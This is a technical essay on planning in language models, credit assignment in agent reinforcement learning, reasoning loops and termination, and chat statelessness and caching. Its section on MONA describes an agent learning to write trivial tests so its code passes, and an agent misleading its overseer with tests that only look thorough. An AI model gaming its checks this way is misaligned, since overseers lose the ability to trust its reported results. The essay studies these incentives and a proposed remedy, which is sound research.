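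The Qwen3 models planned ahead much less. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little planning for how it would end. Near the end of the line, features that signal an approaching line break caused the network to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

When the researchers suppressed the original sound at the end of the first line and inserted another, the larger models matched the new sound about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. The researchers then removed the last word of each new line and had the model fill it in with the new sound still inserted. The model produced the new rhyme no more often than when it started from the original line, so the changes to the earlier words hadn't made the new rhyme more likely. A few couplets contained short-range plans, such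 as a "night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model holds the rhyme it will use. They took pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced its internal state at a single position with the state from the second, then checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear".

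The line break is the last position before the second line starts. If copying the state there changes the rhyme, the model has already carried the sound forward and relies on it from that position. The researchers tested 14 models from three families. Copying all layers at the line break produced the new rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, and between 0% and 7% of the time in the other 13. Most of those 13 switched rhymes when the researchers copied the state at the word "fear", so they were still using the state at that word while writing the second line.

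But a simple classifier could also predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models. As with the animals, the state contained the information, but the model did not depend on it. Size alone does not explain the difference either, because one of the models that failed the test has 70 billion weights.

The study used only five pairs of prompts for the copying experiments, so the percentages are rough. It also measured only the final rhyme, not whether the model adapted the rest of the line to it. The study therefore shows forward planning in Gemma-3-27B. Among these models, there is evidence of backward planning over a whole line only for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

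A forward pass that plans is still closed, since everything it leaves for later passes is determined by the tokens and the weights. But its output shows less of what it computed. The probabilities after "is" show that "an" is likely, but not that the network has already selected "accountant". In the open models, such planning mostly covers a few words, but these models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and planning increased with size in the Qwen3 family.

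### Three ways to divide a run into actions

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual first stage of training does little to encourage planning. In that stage, a model predicts the next token of existing text. If it wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", training penalises that prediction, but the text then supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text and becomes more likely to repeat what earns a reward. If it writes "a" where it needed "an", the mistake stays in the text and can spoil what follows. Hanna and Ameisen think this may put more pressure on models to plan, but they did not test it.

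A reinforcement learning problem consists of states, actions and rewards. The model sees a state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and perhaps a reward. For a language model, developers can choose what counts as one action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how reinforcement learning methods distribute credit, describes treating each token or each turn as an action. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes treating a whole response as a single action. Let x be the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens of a response, and r the reward. In a run with several turns, let qₙ be what the model receives at turn n, such as a tool's result, and Yₙ the model's complete response.

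| | Token as action | Response as action | Turn as action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x | q₁, Y₁, …, qₙ₋₁, Yₙ₋₁, qₙ |
| Action | yₜ | the whole response y | Yₙ |
| Next state | the same text plus yₜ | none | the same text plus Yₙ and qₙ₊₁ |
| Reward | 0 until the last token, then r | r | 0 until the last turn, then r |

The middle column is a contextual bandit. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", another name for a slot machine, where each pull of the lever gets one payout and has no effect on the next pull. "Contextual" means that the player sees something before pulling, in this case the prompt.

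For a single response, training can change the weights in the same way whether each token or the whole response counts as the action. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. The simplest methods change the weights in proportion to the credit times the slope of this logarithm. If every token gets the credit that the whole response would get, the change is the same in both cases. The choice of action matters when a method gives some tokens more credit than others, or limits how far each action's probability may move in one update.

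Turns are different because input from outside the model arrives between them. In the token version, most steps add one token that the model generated, but the step at the end of a turn can add a whole web page.

### One reward shared among ten tokens

Suppose an agent has to buy a blue cotton shirt in an online shop. It writes a search of five tokens, then three tokens to open a product page and two to buy the shirt. The reward is 1 if the shirt is right and 0 if it isn't, and it comes only at the end. The agent tries the task four times and succeeds once. (The numbers are invented, but the calculations follow published methods.)

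A popular method called GRPO, in its simplest form, compares each run's reward with the average reward of its group. The average here is 0.25, so each of the ten tokens in the successful run gets credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Every token in the three failed runs gets −0.25, including those in good searches that came before a bad purchase.

Another method, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the final reward from the text so far. Say the critic estimates 0.25 after reading the task, 0.75 after the search results and 0.70 after the product page. If each turn is an action, its credit is the change in the estimate:

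- search: 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50
- opening the product page: 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05
- buying: 1 − 0.70 = 0.30

These add up to 0.75, the same total that the group comparison gave to every token. All five tokens of the search now get 0.50. (Full versions of PPO also blend in later changes, which this example leaves out.)

If each token is an action, the critic makes an estimate before every token. Before the five tokens of the search, it might estimate 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.45. The tokens then get 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0 and 0.30, which again add up to 0.50. The last token may be only a closing bracket, but it gets the most, mainly because the search results arrived straight after it.

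The problem gets worse as runs get longer. Zhang cites one set-up for fixing software in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. If every turn gets the same credit, a wrong tool call at turn 3 is penalized as much as dozens of correct calls after it.

What counts as one action also determines how far ahead training can reach. Many methods multiply future rewards by a discount for each step of delay. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the weight of a reward at the end of an agent's run depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. If each turn is a step and the reward is ten turns away, it counts for 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90 of its value. If each token is a step and the reward is 1,000 tokens away, it counts for about 0.00004 of its value, so it has almost no effect on what the agent learns to do at that point.

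### What happened when researchers changed the unit

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with two versions of PPO, one that treats each token as an action and one that treats each turn as an action. They trained small Qwen models on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The table gives average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

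| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | training collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | training collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | training collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Treating turns instead of tokens as actions improved the result by 19% and 29% on Sokoban, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the critic having an easier task, since every step now has the same form. The switch also has two other effects, which the table doesn't separate from this one. PPO ignores updates that would change an action's probability too much, so with turns as actions it ignores a whole response at a time. The turn version also works with discounts below 1, which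 in Li and colleagues' experience made the token version fail.

SeeUPO changes the order of training as well as the unit. It treats each turn as if a different agent had taken it, with all the agents sharing the final reward, and it updates the last turn first. Suppose this update makes the model 1.2 times as likely to buy the shirt as it was in the successful run. For the turn before, SeeUPO multiplies that run's credit of 0.75 by 1.2, giving 0.90. The credit for the search therefore depends on how the model would use the results after its later turns have been improved.

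Hu and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks in which agents complete tasks by calling software functions. With Qwen3-14B, the average success rate was 30.2% before training, 39.4% with PPO, 42.4% with GRPO and 60.8% with SeeUPO. With the older Qwen2.5-14B, SeeUPO reached 53.1% and the best other method reached 42.8%. Training with SeeUPO took about one and a half times as long per step.

The larger unit can't explain this gain by itself, because its effect depends on how a method passes credit between units. GSPO, another method in the comparison, also works with whole responses, but it reached only 39.3% with Qwen3-14B, less than GRPO. Updating the turns from first to last instead of last to first lowered SeeUPO's result from 60.8% to 55.2%, and a random order lowered it to 42.3%. Without a routine rescaling of the credit, SeeUPO reached 47.1%.

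### Training on a run and using one answer

In both Turn-PPO and SeeUPO, the action is a single turn, but the reward comes from the whole run. The search for the shirt received 0.50 because it made a later purchase more likely to succeed, not because anyone judged the search itself useful. This kind of training therefore favours early turns that help the run succeed.

A user may then call the same model once and read one answer. Because the model was trained on whole runs, that answer may resemble the first step of a longer run. A coding model might lay out a file to suit later edits, or a research assistant might return a broad list because in training it always had further turns to narrow it down. This is an inference from how the training works. Li and colleagues and Hu and colleagues scored complete runs and did not compare single answers from models trained in different ways.

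Such an effect doesn't require latent planning. The "accountant" experiments looked for a representation of a later word that influences an earlier one. A model trained on whole runs could habitually open in a certain way without representing the later steps. A search for planning features could then find nothing, even though the model has the habit only because of what followed such openings in training.

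This matters for the claim that a model is a tool, because a person who reads and judges every answer controls what happens next but not what training selected those answers for. The result will often be harmless or even welcome, but it is a problem when the early step that leads to the highest reward is one the person would not want.

### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, is meant to remove that incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving discounts aside, trains the action at turn n on all the rewards from then on:

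rₙ + rₙ₊₁ + … + r_N

MONA trains it on the reward for that step alone, plus an overseer's approval of the action:

rₙ + approvalₙ

The overseer may think about the future and approve of a step because it looks promising. But the credit for that step depends only on the overseer's judgement, whatever happens later.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward is the share of tests that the program passes. The program might pass seven of ten thorough tests, for a reward of 0.7, but it would get 1.0 with one trivial test. Ordinary training gives the first turn, in which the agent writes the tests, credit for that result, which teaches the agent to write trivial tests. Under MONA, this reward counts only towards writing the program. The reward for writing the tests is the overseer's approval, which might be 0.9 for the thorough set and 0.2 for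 the trivial one. The overseer only needs to prefer good tests, and doesn't need to notice that trivial tests are part of a trick.

However, MONA gives the agent no reason to learn an unusual first step if the overseer can't see why it would lead to an excellent result, whereas ordinary training would discover it from the outcome. A person or another model also has to judge every step, so the earlier bug fix with 41 generations would need 41 judgements instead of one check of the finished repair. And an agent can still learn to mislead the overseer within a single step, for instance by writing tests that look thorough but check very little.

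MONA applies the same idea as the myopic training that Wu and colleagues used, but to steps instead of forward passes. Wu and colleagues stopped training from rewarding one pass for helping another, which raised GPT-2's loss by 0.12. MONA allows training to reward a pass for helping others in the same step, so a model that writes thousands of reasoning tokens in one turn can still plan across all of them. How much MONA restricts therefore depends on what the developer counts as a step. If the entire agent run is one step, there are no later steps to cut off, and training can again reward the first turn for helping the last.

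## One generation: a reasoning model that has to decide when to stop

We can treat a whole response as one action only if the response ends, and a reasoning model working on a contest problem is not guaranteed to stop.

In one problem from the 2025 AIME, the letters A to L are grouped at random into six pairs. Each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the six words are listed alphabetically. Contestants must find the probability that the last word contains G. Of the 10,395 possible groupings, 1,920 put G in the last word, so the probability is 128/693. AIME answers are whole numbers, so contestants give the sum of the numerator and denominator, 128 + 693 = 821.

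In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave this problem to OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, using code that always picked the most probable token. The model counted the groupings correctly. It then repeatedly derived that each word is a sorted pair, and when it reached the pairs with G, it began repeating a single statement and never stopped.

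Unlike a forward pass, a generation has no built-in limit on its length, and it is transformational only if it ends. A reasoning model has to stop twice, first by writing a special marker that closes its chain of thought and then, after the answer, by writing the stop token.

### When a generation is certain to end

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) calls a model tight if the probability that it generates forever is 0. In a tight model, the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1.

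This can fail even when every single step looks normal. Take a model with two symbols, a and b, whose texts begin with a. After an a, it writes another a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a b, it always writes another b. A text that contains a b therefore never ends, and the finite texts are rows of a's. Their total probability is

0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.7² × 0.1 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3

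The other two thirds of the probability belongs to texts that never end. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes such probability as leaking to infinite sequences. If the model instead stops with probability 0.1 after each b and writes another b with probability 0.9, the probabilities of the finite texts add up to 1.

It isn't enough for the stop token to have some probability at every step. Du and colleagues describe a small network whose stop probability starts at 0.5 and then falls to 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on, always above zero. It falls so fast that the network has about a 30% chance of never stopping. If the stop probability falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of still running after n steps is

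1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

This shrinks to zero, so the second network is tight. Its average text is nevertheless infinitely long, because very long texts remain too likely. In general, provided that no step makes stopping certain, a model is tight exactly when its stop probabilities add up to infinity. (The probability at each step is an average over all the texts that have not yet ended.)

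Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The idea of the proof is that the internal numbers can't grow without limit as the text gets longer:

- The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer lie in a bounded region.
- Attention takes weighted averages of vectors, and an average stays within the same bounds whether it covers ten vectors or ten million. The other operations in a layer are continuous, so they carry one bounded region into another.
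- After the last layer, the vectors still lie in a bounded region, and it is the same region for texts of every length.
- The final step, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities that are always above zero. Over a region of this kind, the probability of the stop token has a smallest value ε, which is also above zero.

The stop token therefore has at least probability ε at every step, whatever the model has written so far. The chance that a generation runs past n tokens is at most

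(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that is about 0.00005, or one generation in 20,000. The proof does not apply to all recurrent networks, which are an older design that updates a stored state after each token. Their computation gets deeper as the text gets longer, so their internal numbers may keep growing. The network with a 30% chance of never stopping is of this kind.

### Why the guarantee promises little

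The theorem shows that ε is above zero but doesn't give its size. Softmax makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so a stop token whose score is 20 below the leading token's has a probability of at most about 0.000000002. If the probability stayed at that level, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 350 million tokens, which is far more than fits in a context window, the longest text a model can process.

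The theorem also concerns the model's own probabilities, which the code that picks tokens can change. Du and colleagues point out that in the repaired two-symbol model, code that always picks the most probable symbol writes "a" forever, because "a" has probability 0.7 and the alternatives have only 0.2 and 0.1.

Random sampling can have the same result if the code first discards unlikely tokens. A common rule keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some total, such as 0.9, and samples only from those. After an a, the rule keeps a and b, whose probabilities add up to 0.9, and discards the stop token. After a b, it keeps only b. Under this rule, none of the model's texts end, even though the model is tight.

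### Loops on contest problems

To measure how often real models loop, Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. They took 20 responses per problem at each of six settings, with a cap of 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it repeated any 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens, so that it appeared at least 20 times.

When the models always picked the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose chains of thought it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. Of two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the one with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its responses and the one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its attempts at the 20 hardest and 13% of its attempts at the 20 easiest.

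A perfect imitator would loop as rarely as its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. They also had the teacher continue the text that OpenThinker3-1.5B wrote on the letter problem just before its final loop. The teacher made substantial progress and did not get stuck.

They then built a toy version of the problem to see how such errors produce loops. A small transformer had to walk from a start point through a junction with five paths, only one of which led to the goal. In the training examples, each step went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, but finding the right path at the junction is hard, and a model that can't tell the five paths apart gives each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so a model that always takes the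 most probable move goes back every time. The trained transformer reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, while guessing a path would have reached it in 20%. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, and the letter problem seems to be an example of it, with restating the fact as the easy move.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the picks are. At temperature T, the code raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the junction this gives:

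| Temperature | Chance of going back | Chance of trying some path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A higher temperature gets the model away from the junction but doesn't help it choose the right path. In a variant whose training examples also explored wrong paths, walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. Similarly, looping in the real models largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

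The second mechanism can occur without a hard step. The training examples showed random choices among the five paths, with a restart after each dead end. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, for instance 0.25 for one path, and it tended to favour the same path again on later visits. When it always took the most probable option, it repeatedly went down the same dead end and reached the goal in 44% of cases. A little randomness is enough to correct such a small error, and the model succeeded about 99% of the time at every positive temperature tested. OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on another AIME problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

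Once a loop has begun, it tends to strengthen itself. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that a 14-billion-weight model's uncertainty about the next token dropped to almost nothing when the model started repeating itself. This weakens the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, because as the repeated text takes nearly all the probability, less remains for every other token, including the stop token. A stop probability measured on ordinary text is therefore of little use for predicting how long a loop will last.

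Duan and colleagues also tested commercial models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, only DeepSeek's reasoning model looped, on a single problem. They then wrote 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of these with reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% and MiMo-V2-Flash on 23.4%. These models date from 2025, so current ones may loop less often.

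Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size. Among their models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the looping rate is 62% at 7 billion weights, 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. But the three Qwen3 models all stay close to 30%, and one 8-billion-weight model has a rate of only 15%. Larger models seem to loop less within some families, but how a model was trained can matter more than its size.

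### Reasoning that has to be cut off

A chain of thought can also run on without repeating itself word for word. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four states: direct answering, effective reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. In excessive reflection, the model keeps returning to similar doubts and adds little that is new, so a search for repeated 30-grams could miss it. In persistent looping, the model repeats identical content and does not end naturally within the available budget. The definition has to mention a budget because observers can only see that a generation was still running when something stopped it.

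When the software company JetBrains compared its own model with others, the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B failed to end their chain of thought on a non-trivial fraction of prompts (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*). Without a cap, these models used a lot of compute and scored close to zero, because they filled the context window with reasoning and never answered. The team gave every reasoning model a budget of 32,000 tokens, which it calls generous but arbitrary, since Qwen's developers publish no official figure for these models.

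A reasoning budget limits only the model's reasoning, while a cap on the whole response also limits the answer. When the reasoning budget runs out, the serving software ends the reasoning phase, and the model writes an answer based on what it has worked out so far. The generation can still end with a stop token, even though the software cut the reasoning short.

Kojic and colleagues suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own output. The temperature setting may also have contributed, because Kojic's team ran most of its benchmarks at temperature 0, where Pipis and colleagues saw the most loops. Pipis and colleagues found that a light round of reinforcement learning hardly changed how often Phi-4-reasoning looped.

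Developers can try to teach a model to finish in time. In JetBrains' own reinforcement learning, the reward shrinks steadily over the final stretch before the maximum length. If a correct response normally earns 1 and the lowest reward is 0, a correct response that ends halfway through this stretch earns 0.5. This encourages the model to finish sooner. The training drops responses that exceed the maximum, so the model learns nothing directly from a response stuck in a loop.

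### Where the model stops can change the answer

Suppose a model working on the letter problem writes that the answer is 821, checks it and writes 821 again, but then writes that its method may be wrong and ends with 819. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this answer drift, meaning that the final answer is wrong although the right one appeared earlier in the chain. Stopping after either 821 would have given the correct answer.

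In 960 reasoning chains that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote for AIME problems, accuracy fell steadily with length. Harder problems also take longer, so that alone doesn't show that long reasoning reduces accuracy. Drift is more direct evidence, because the model had already written down the right answer before moving to a wrong one. But later reflection can also correct a wrong answer, and a rule that always keeps the first answer would lose those corrections.

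Lee and colleagues used the intermediate answers to divide credit among stretches of reasoning during training, adding credit to those that led to a right answer and subtracting it from those that led to a wrong one. This gave a modest overall gain. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, their best version scored 59.5%, compared with 58.1% for the same method without the division and 55.7% for the model before this training. On AIME 2025, however, the division lowered the score from 50.3% to 47.5%.

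Drift also affects whether a generation is closed. Raising the cap from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens can change how likely each answer is for the same prompt. The cap is therefore part of the input, along with the prompt and the rule for picking tokens.

### Output or fragment

Companies that sell access to models report why each generation ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, lists seven reasons, which differ in what stops the loop and what the caller has received.

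| Why the generation ended | What halted it | What the caller has |
|---|---|---|
| The model finished | the model's own stop token | an output |
| A stop string appeared | code looking for text that the caller chose | an output by the caller's rule |
| It reached the length cap | code counting tokens | a fragment |
| The context window was full | code counting tokens | a fragment |
| Refusal | a safety classifier | no answer, or a fragment |
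| Request for a tool that the caller runs | the model's request | a complete request, but not yet an answer |
| Pause in work with the provider's own tools | a limit on rounds, 10 by default | a fragment of a turn |

Claude sometimes returns an empty response of two or three tokens, typically after a tool result, and the interface reports that it finished normally. Formally, this is an output of the kind in the first row, but it contains no answer.

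A stop string is text, such as "END", that the caller chooses to mark where generation should stop. If a programmer asks for one contest solution and sets "Problem 2" as the stop string, the result may be what the programmer wanted, even though the model would have continued. But if the solution itself mentions Problem 2, perhaps to say that it uses the same trick, generation stops before the solution is finished. A reader can't tell from the text which of these happened, because that depends on what the caller meant to receive.

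If a length cap ends the generation, the text is incomplete unless the model happened to have just finished. Anthropic's page suggests either raising the cap or sending a new request that contains the partial text and a message asking the model to continue. The added message changes the prompt, so the model may repeat a line or take up the solution differently instead of simply resuming the old generation. If the code fed back exactly the same tokens and nothing else, each next token would have the same probabilities as it would have had without the cut, and the two pieces would together be one generation.

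A model can refuse by writing that it won't help and then producing the stop token, which makes the refusal an ordinary output. The refusal in the table instead comes from a classifier, a separate program that checks for policy breaches. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes the classifier as intervening while the text is streaming. The unit then includes the classifier, because what the caller receives no longer depends only on the prompt and the model's weights. Anthropic suggests retrying most refused requests on another of its models, in which case two models process the same question.

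Someone who calls the model directly sees the pause when it outputs a tool call. A harness usually hides this pause because it normally runs the tool before returning anything, according to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software.

### Whether the reasoning belongs to the output

On the letter problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B produced thousands of tokens of output if the chain of thought counts, but none if only the answer does. The second description is more useful to someone who wants the probability of a G in the last word. Under that description, the chain serves the same role as a compiler's intermediate results, and only the text after the closing marker has to be complete.

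The marker is not a fully reliable boundary between reasoning and answer. JetBrains also trained a version of its model to answer without a chain of thought. During an early reinforcement learning run, this version began to reason inside its answers, using phrases such as "But wait" but no markers. By the end of that run, its mathematics answers contained an average of 7.3 such words. A penalty on them reduced the average to 0.6. A program that uses the marker to separate reasoning from answer would have shown the user all of that reasoning as part of the answer.

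Whether the chain of thought counts as output also depends on the purpose. It does for someone checking whether a model reached its answer honestly, because they need to read it, while someone paying for the tokens needs to know at least its length.

### A tool that gives one answer

When a tool's unit is one answer, the person still decides what to do with the result, even if the model loops. A model that repeats itself for 30,000 tokens wastes time and money, but it does nothing in the outside world as long as no tool is connected. A length cap limits the waste and guarantees that generation ends, whatever the model's stop probability. The system of model, picking rule and cap therefore meets the condition that a transformational unit must end, even where the model alone might run on for millions of tokens.

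The cap doesn't guarantee an answer, and the person needs to know why the chain ended to judge the result properly. A chain cut off just after its first "821" can look finished, and so can one cut off after a wrong intermediate answer. Anthropic's interface gives the reason in a separate field, and when it streams the text, the reason arrives only near the end. If an application shows only the text, its user can't tell a short answer from a truncated one.

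A program that receives the cut-off text may act on it. Suppose a model writes a command to delete the folder "project/old" and the cap cuts it off after "project". A person would probably notice that something is missing, but a program that ran the command would delete the whole project. When the cap cuts off a tool request, Anthropic advises sending the original request to the model again with a higher cap, so that the program acts only on a complete tool request.

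## One chat session: what is resent, what is cached and what is remembered

A program can resend a failed request because the request contains everything the model needs. In a chat, that includes the conversation so far, so someone has to store it between messages.

### One chat, run in two ways

Take a chat of three messages. The developer's instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each message 100 and each reply 400, with no chain of thought for now. In the first version, the client (the program on the user's side) keeps the history and resends all of it every time:

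- request 1: 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 tokens
- request 2: 1,100 + 400 + 100 = 1,600 tokens
- request 3: 1,600 + 400 + 100 = 2,100 tokens

Request number k carries 600 + 500k tokens, so the first three requests total 4,800 tokens. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. Over 100 messages, the client would send about 2.6 million tokens, although the last request contains only 50,600.

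In the second version, the provider stores the history. The client sends 1,100 tokens at the start, then only 100 new tokens and an identifier for the stored conversation with each later request, for a total of 1,300 tokens. OpenAI offers both versions. It keeps stored responses for 30 days by default and conversation objects without that time limit. Developers who use Claude resend the full history by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Since November 2, they have also been able to leave it on the server with a test feature called message threads, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). A thread expires five minutes after its last request.

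The model receives the same text whether or not the client resends the earlier messages. Aleph Alpha's *Multi-Turn Conversations* gives an example in which the client sends "I have 5 apples.", then "I give away 2.", then a third message that needs both. The client sends only the new message each time, but the server goes through the whole chain on every request. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input, even if the client didn't resend them.

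A component is stateless if it keeps nothing from one call that affects the result of the next. *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) describes language models as stateless function calls whose input is the conversation so far plus the new message. Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer who explained that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging model file, so the second message in a chat can go to a machine that never processed the first.

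Anthropic points out that developers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves. If a developer inserts "The largest planet is Saturn." as the model's first reply, the model continues from a history in which it gave that answer, and it has no separate record of what it actually wrote.

The model is stateless in both versions, but the service is not. In the second version, the message "And the smallest?" gets different replies depending on which history its identifier points to, and the service can't continue the chat at all once it has deleted that history. (The difference matters outside engineering too, since a commercial dispute has turned on the word "stateless".)

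The session as a whole fails the first condition for a transformational system, because the user writes the second message after reading the first reply. Each of the three replies meets that condition if the history counts as part of its input. In the formula for a reactive system's steps, the old state is the history, the output is the reply, and the new state is the history with the latest message and reply added. OpenAI lets a developer start several continuations from the same stored response, so the history can branch. A session with branches has no single last output, which is another reason to treat it as separate generations joined by a person's choices.

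### What the key-value cache stores

The network doesn't have to process all 2,100 tokens again when they are resent. In each layer, it computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. To process the newest token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, which gives one score per token. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of the values. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

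Attention in chat models is causal, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The key and value of token 500 are therefore the same whether the text ends there or continues for another 10,000 tokens. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is why a server can store them. For token 501, the network computes one new query, key and value in each layer and reads the 500 older keys and values from memory. It doesn't need the old queries, because each query is used only at its own position.

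Generation has two phases. In prefill, the network processes the prompt and fills the cache. In decoding, it writes the reply one token at a time and adds each token's keys and values to the cache. In the example, the first request has a prefill of 1,100 tokens followed by 400 decoding steps. If the server still has the cache when the second message arrives, it needs to process only about 100 new tokens before starting the reply.

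The server can reuse the cache only up to the first difference between the old text and the new one. Adding a message at the end leaves the existing cache valid. Changing the first word of the instructions makes the whole cache useless, because the cached values for every later token may depend on that word.

A server can reuse a cache whether or not it also stores the conversation. For the three requests together:

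| Who keeps the history | Cache reused between requests | Tokens the client sends | Prompt tokens the network processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | no | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Client | yes | 4,800 | about 1,300 |
| Provider | no | 1,300 | 4,800 |
| Provider | yes | 1,300 | about 1,300 |

The cache takes up a lot of memory. Consider a model with 32 layers and 8 sets of keys and values per layer (called heads), each with 128 numbers of 2 bytes. One token then needs

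2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

The first 2 accounts for the server storing both keys and values. A history of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.3 GB, and the example chat, with 2,500 tokens after its last reply, takes about 330 MB. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite 84 GB for asking a model with 70 billion weights one question about a 128,000-token text.

### Saved work or extra memory

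A token's number in the vocabulary fits into 4 bytes, so this cache is about 33,000 times as large as the text behind it. Yet it contains no information that the text and the weights don't already determine. Let C be the cache, so that C = g(text) for some fixed calculation g. If the probabilities of the next reply are h(text, C), then

h(text, C) = h(text, g(text))

and the right-hand side depends only on the text. A server could delete the cache after every reply and rebuild it before the next one, and the chat would be slower but otherwise the same. A cache of this kind is saved work and not extra memory.

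In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the cache. Six open models with 135 million to 4 billion weights each generated the same 30 tokens with and without it, always picking the most probable token. The team also built a version that stores one vector per token and recomputes the keys and values from it when needed. For a Google model with 4 billion weights, this reduced storage from 136 KB to 5 KB per token. Some of that model's layers use only a limited window of recent tokens. For those layers, the recalculation also needs each token's position within the window, which again follows from the text.

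The argument assumes that somebody still has the text. If a provider deleted a conversation but kept its cache, the cache would be the only copy of what the user wrote, and it would be memory in the ordinary sense.

### Why the same request can get a different reply

The equation above is about exact arithmetic, but computers round, so changing the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Then (1,230 + 4) + 4 is 1,230, because each 4 is lost in rounding, whereas 1,230 + (4 + 4) is 1,240.

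*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that, in a common 16-bit number format, runs with and without the cache add numbers in different orders and consistently produced different tokens. The difference was reproducible on the same hardware, so it was not random noise.

The experiment in which six models wrote identical tokens may not contradict this. Qasim and colleagues prove exact equality only for calculations that keep the same order of operations, and 30 tokens may be too few for a rounding difference to show. In a September 2025 experiment described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the first difference appeared at token 103. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and always picked the most probable token. It produced 80 different completions of 1,000 tokens, and the most common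 one appeared 78 times. At token 103, 992 completions said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

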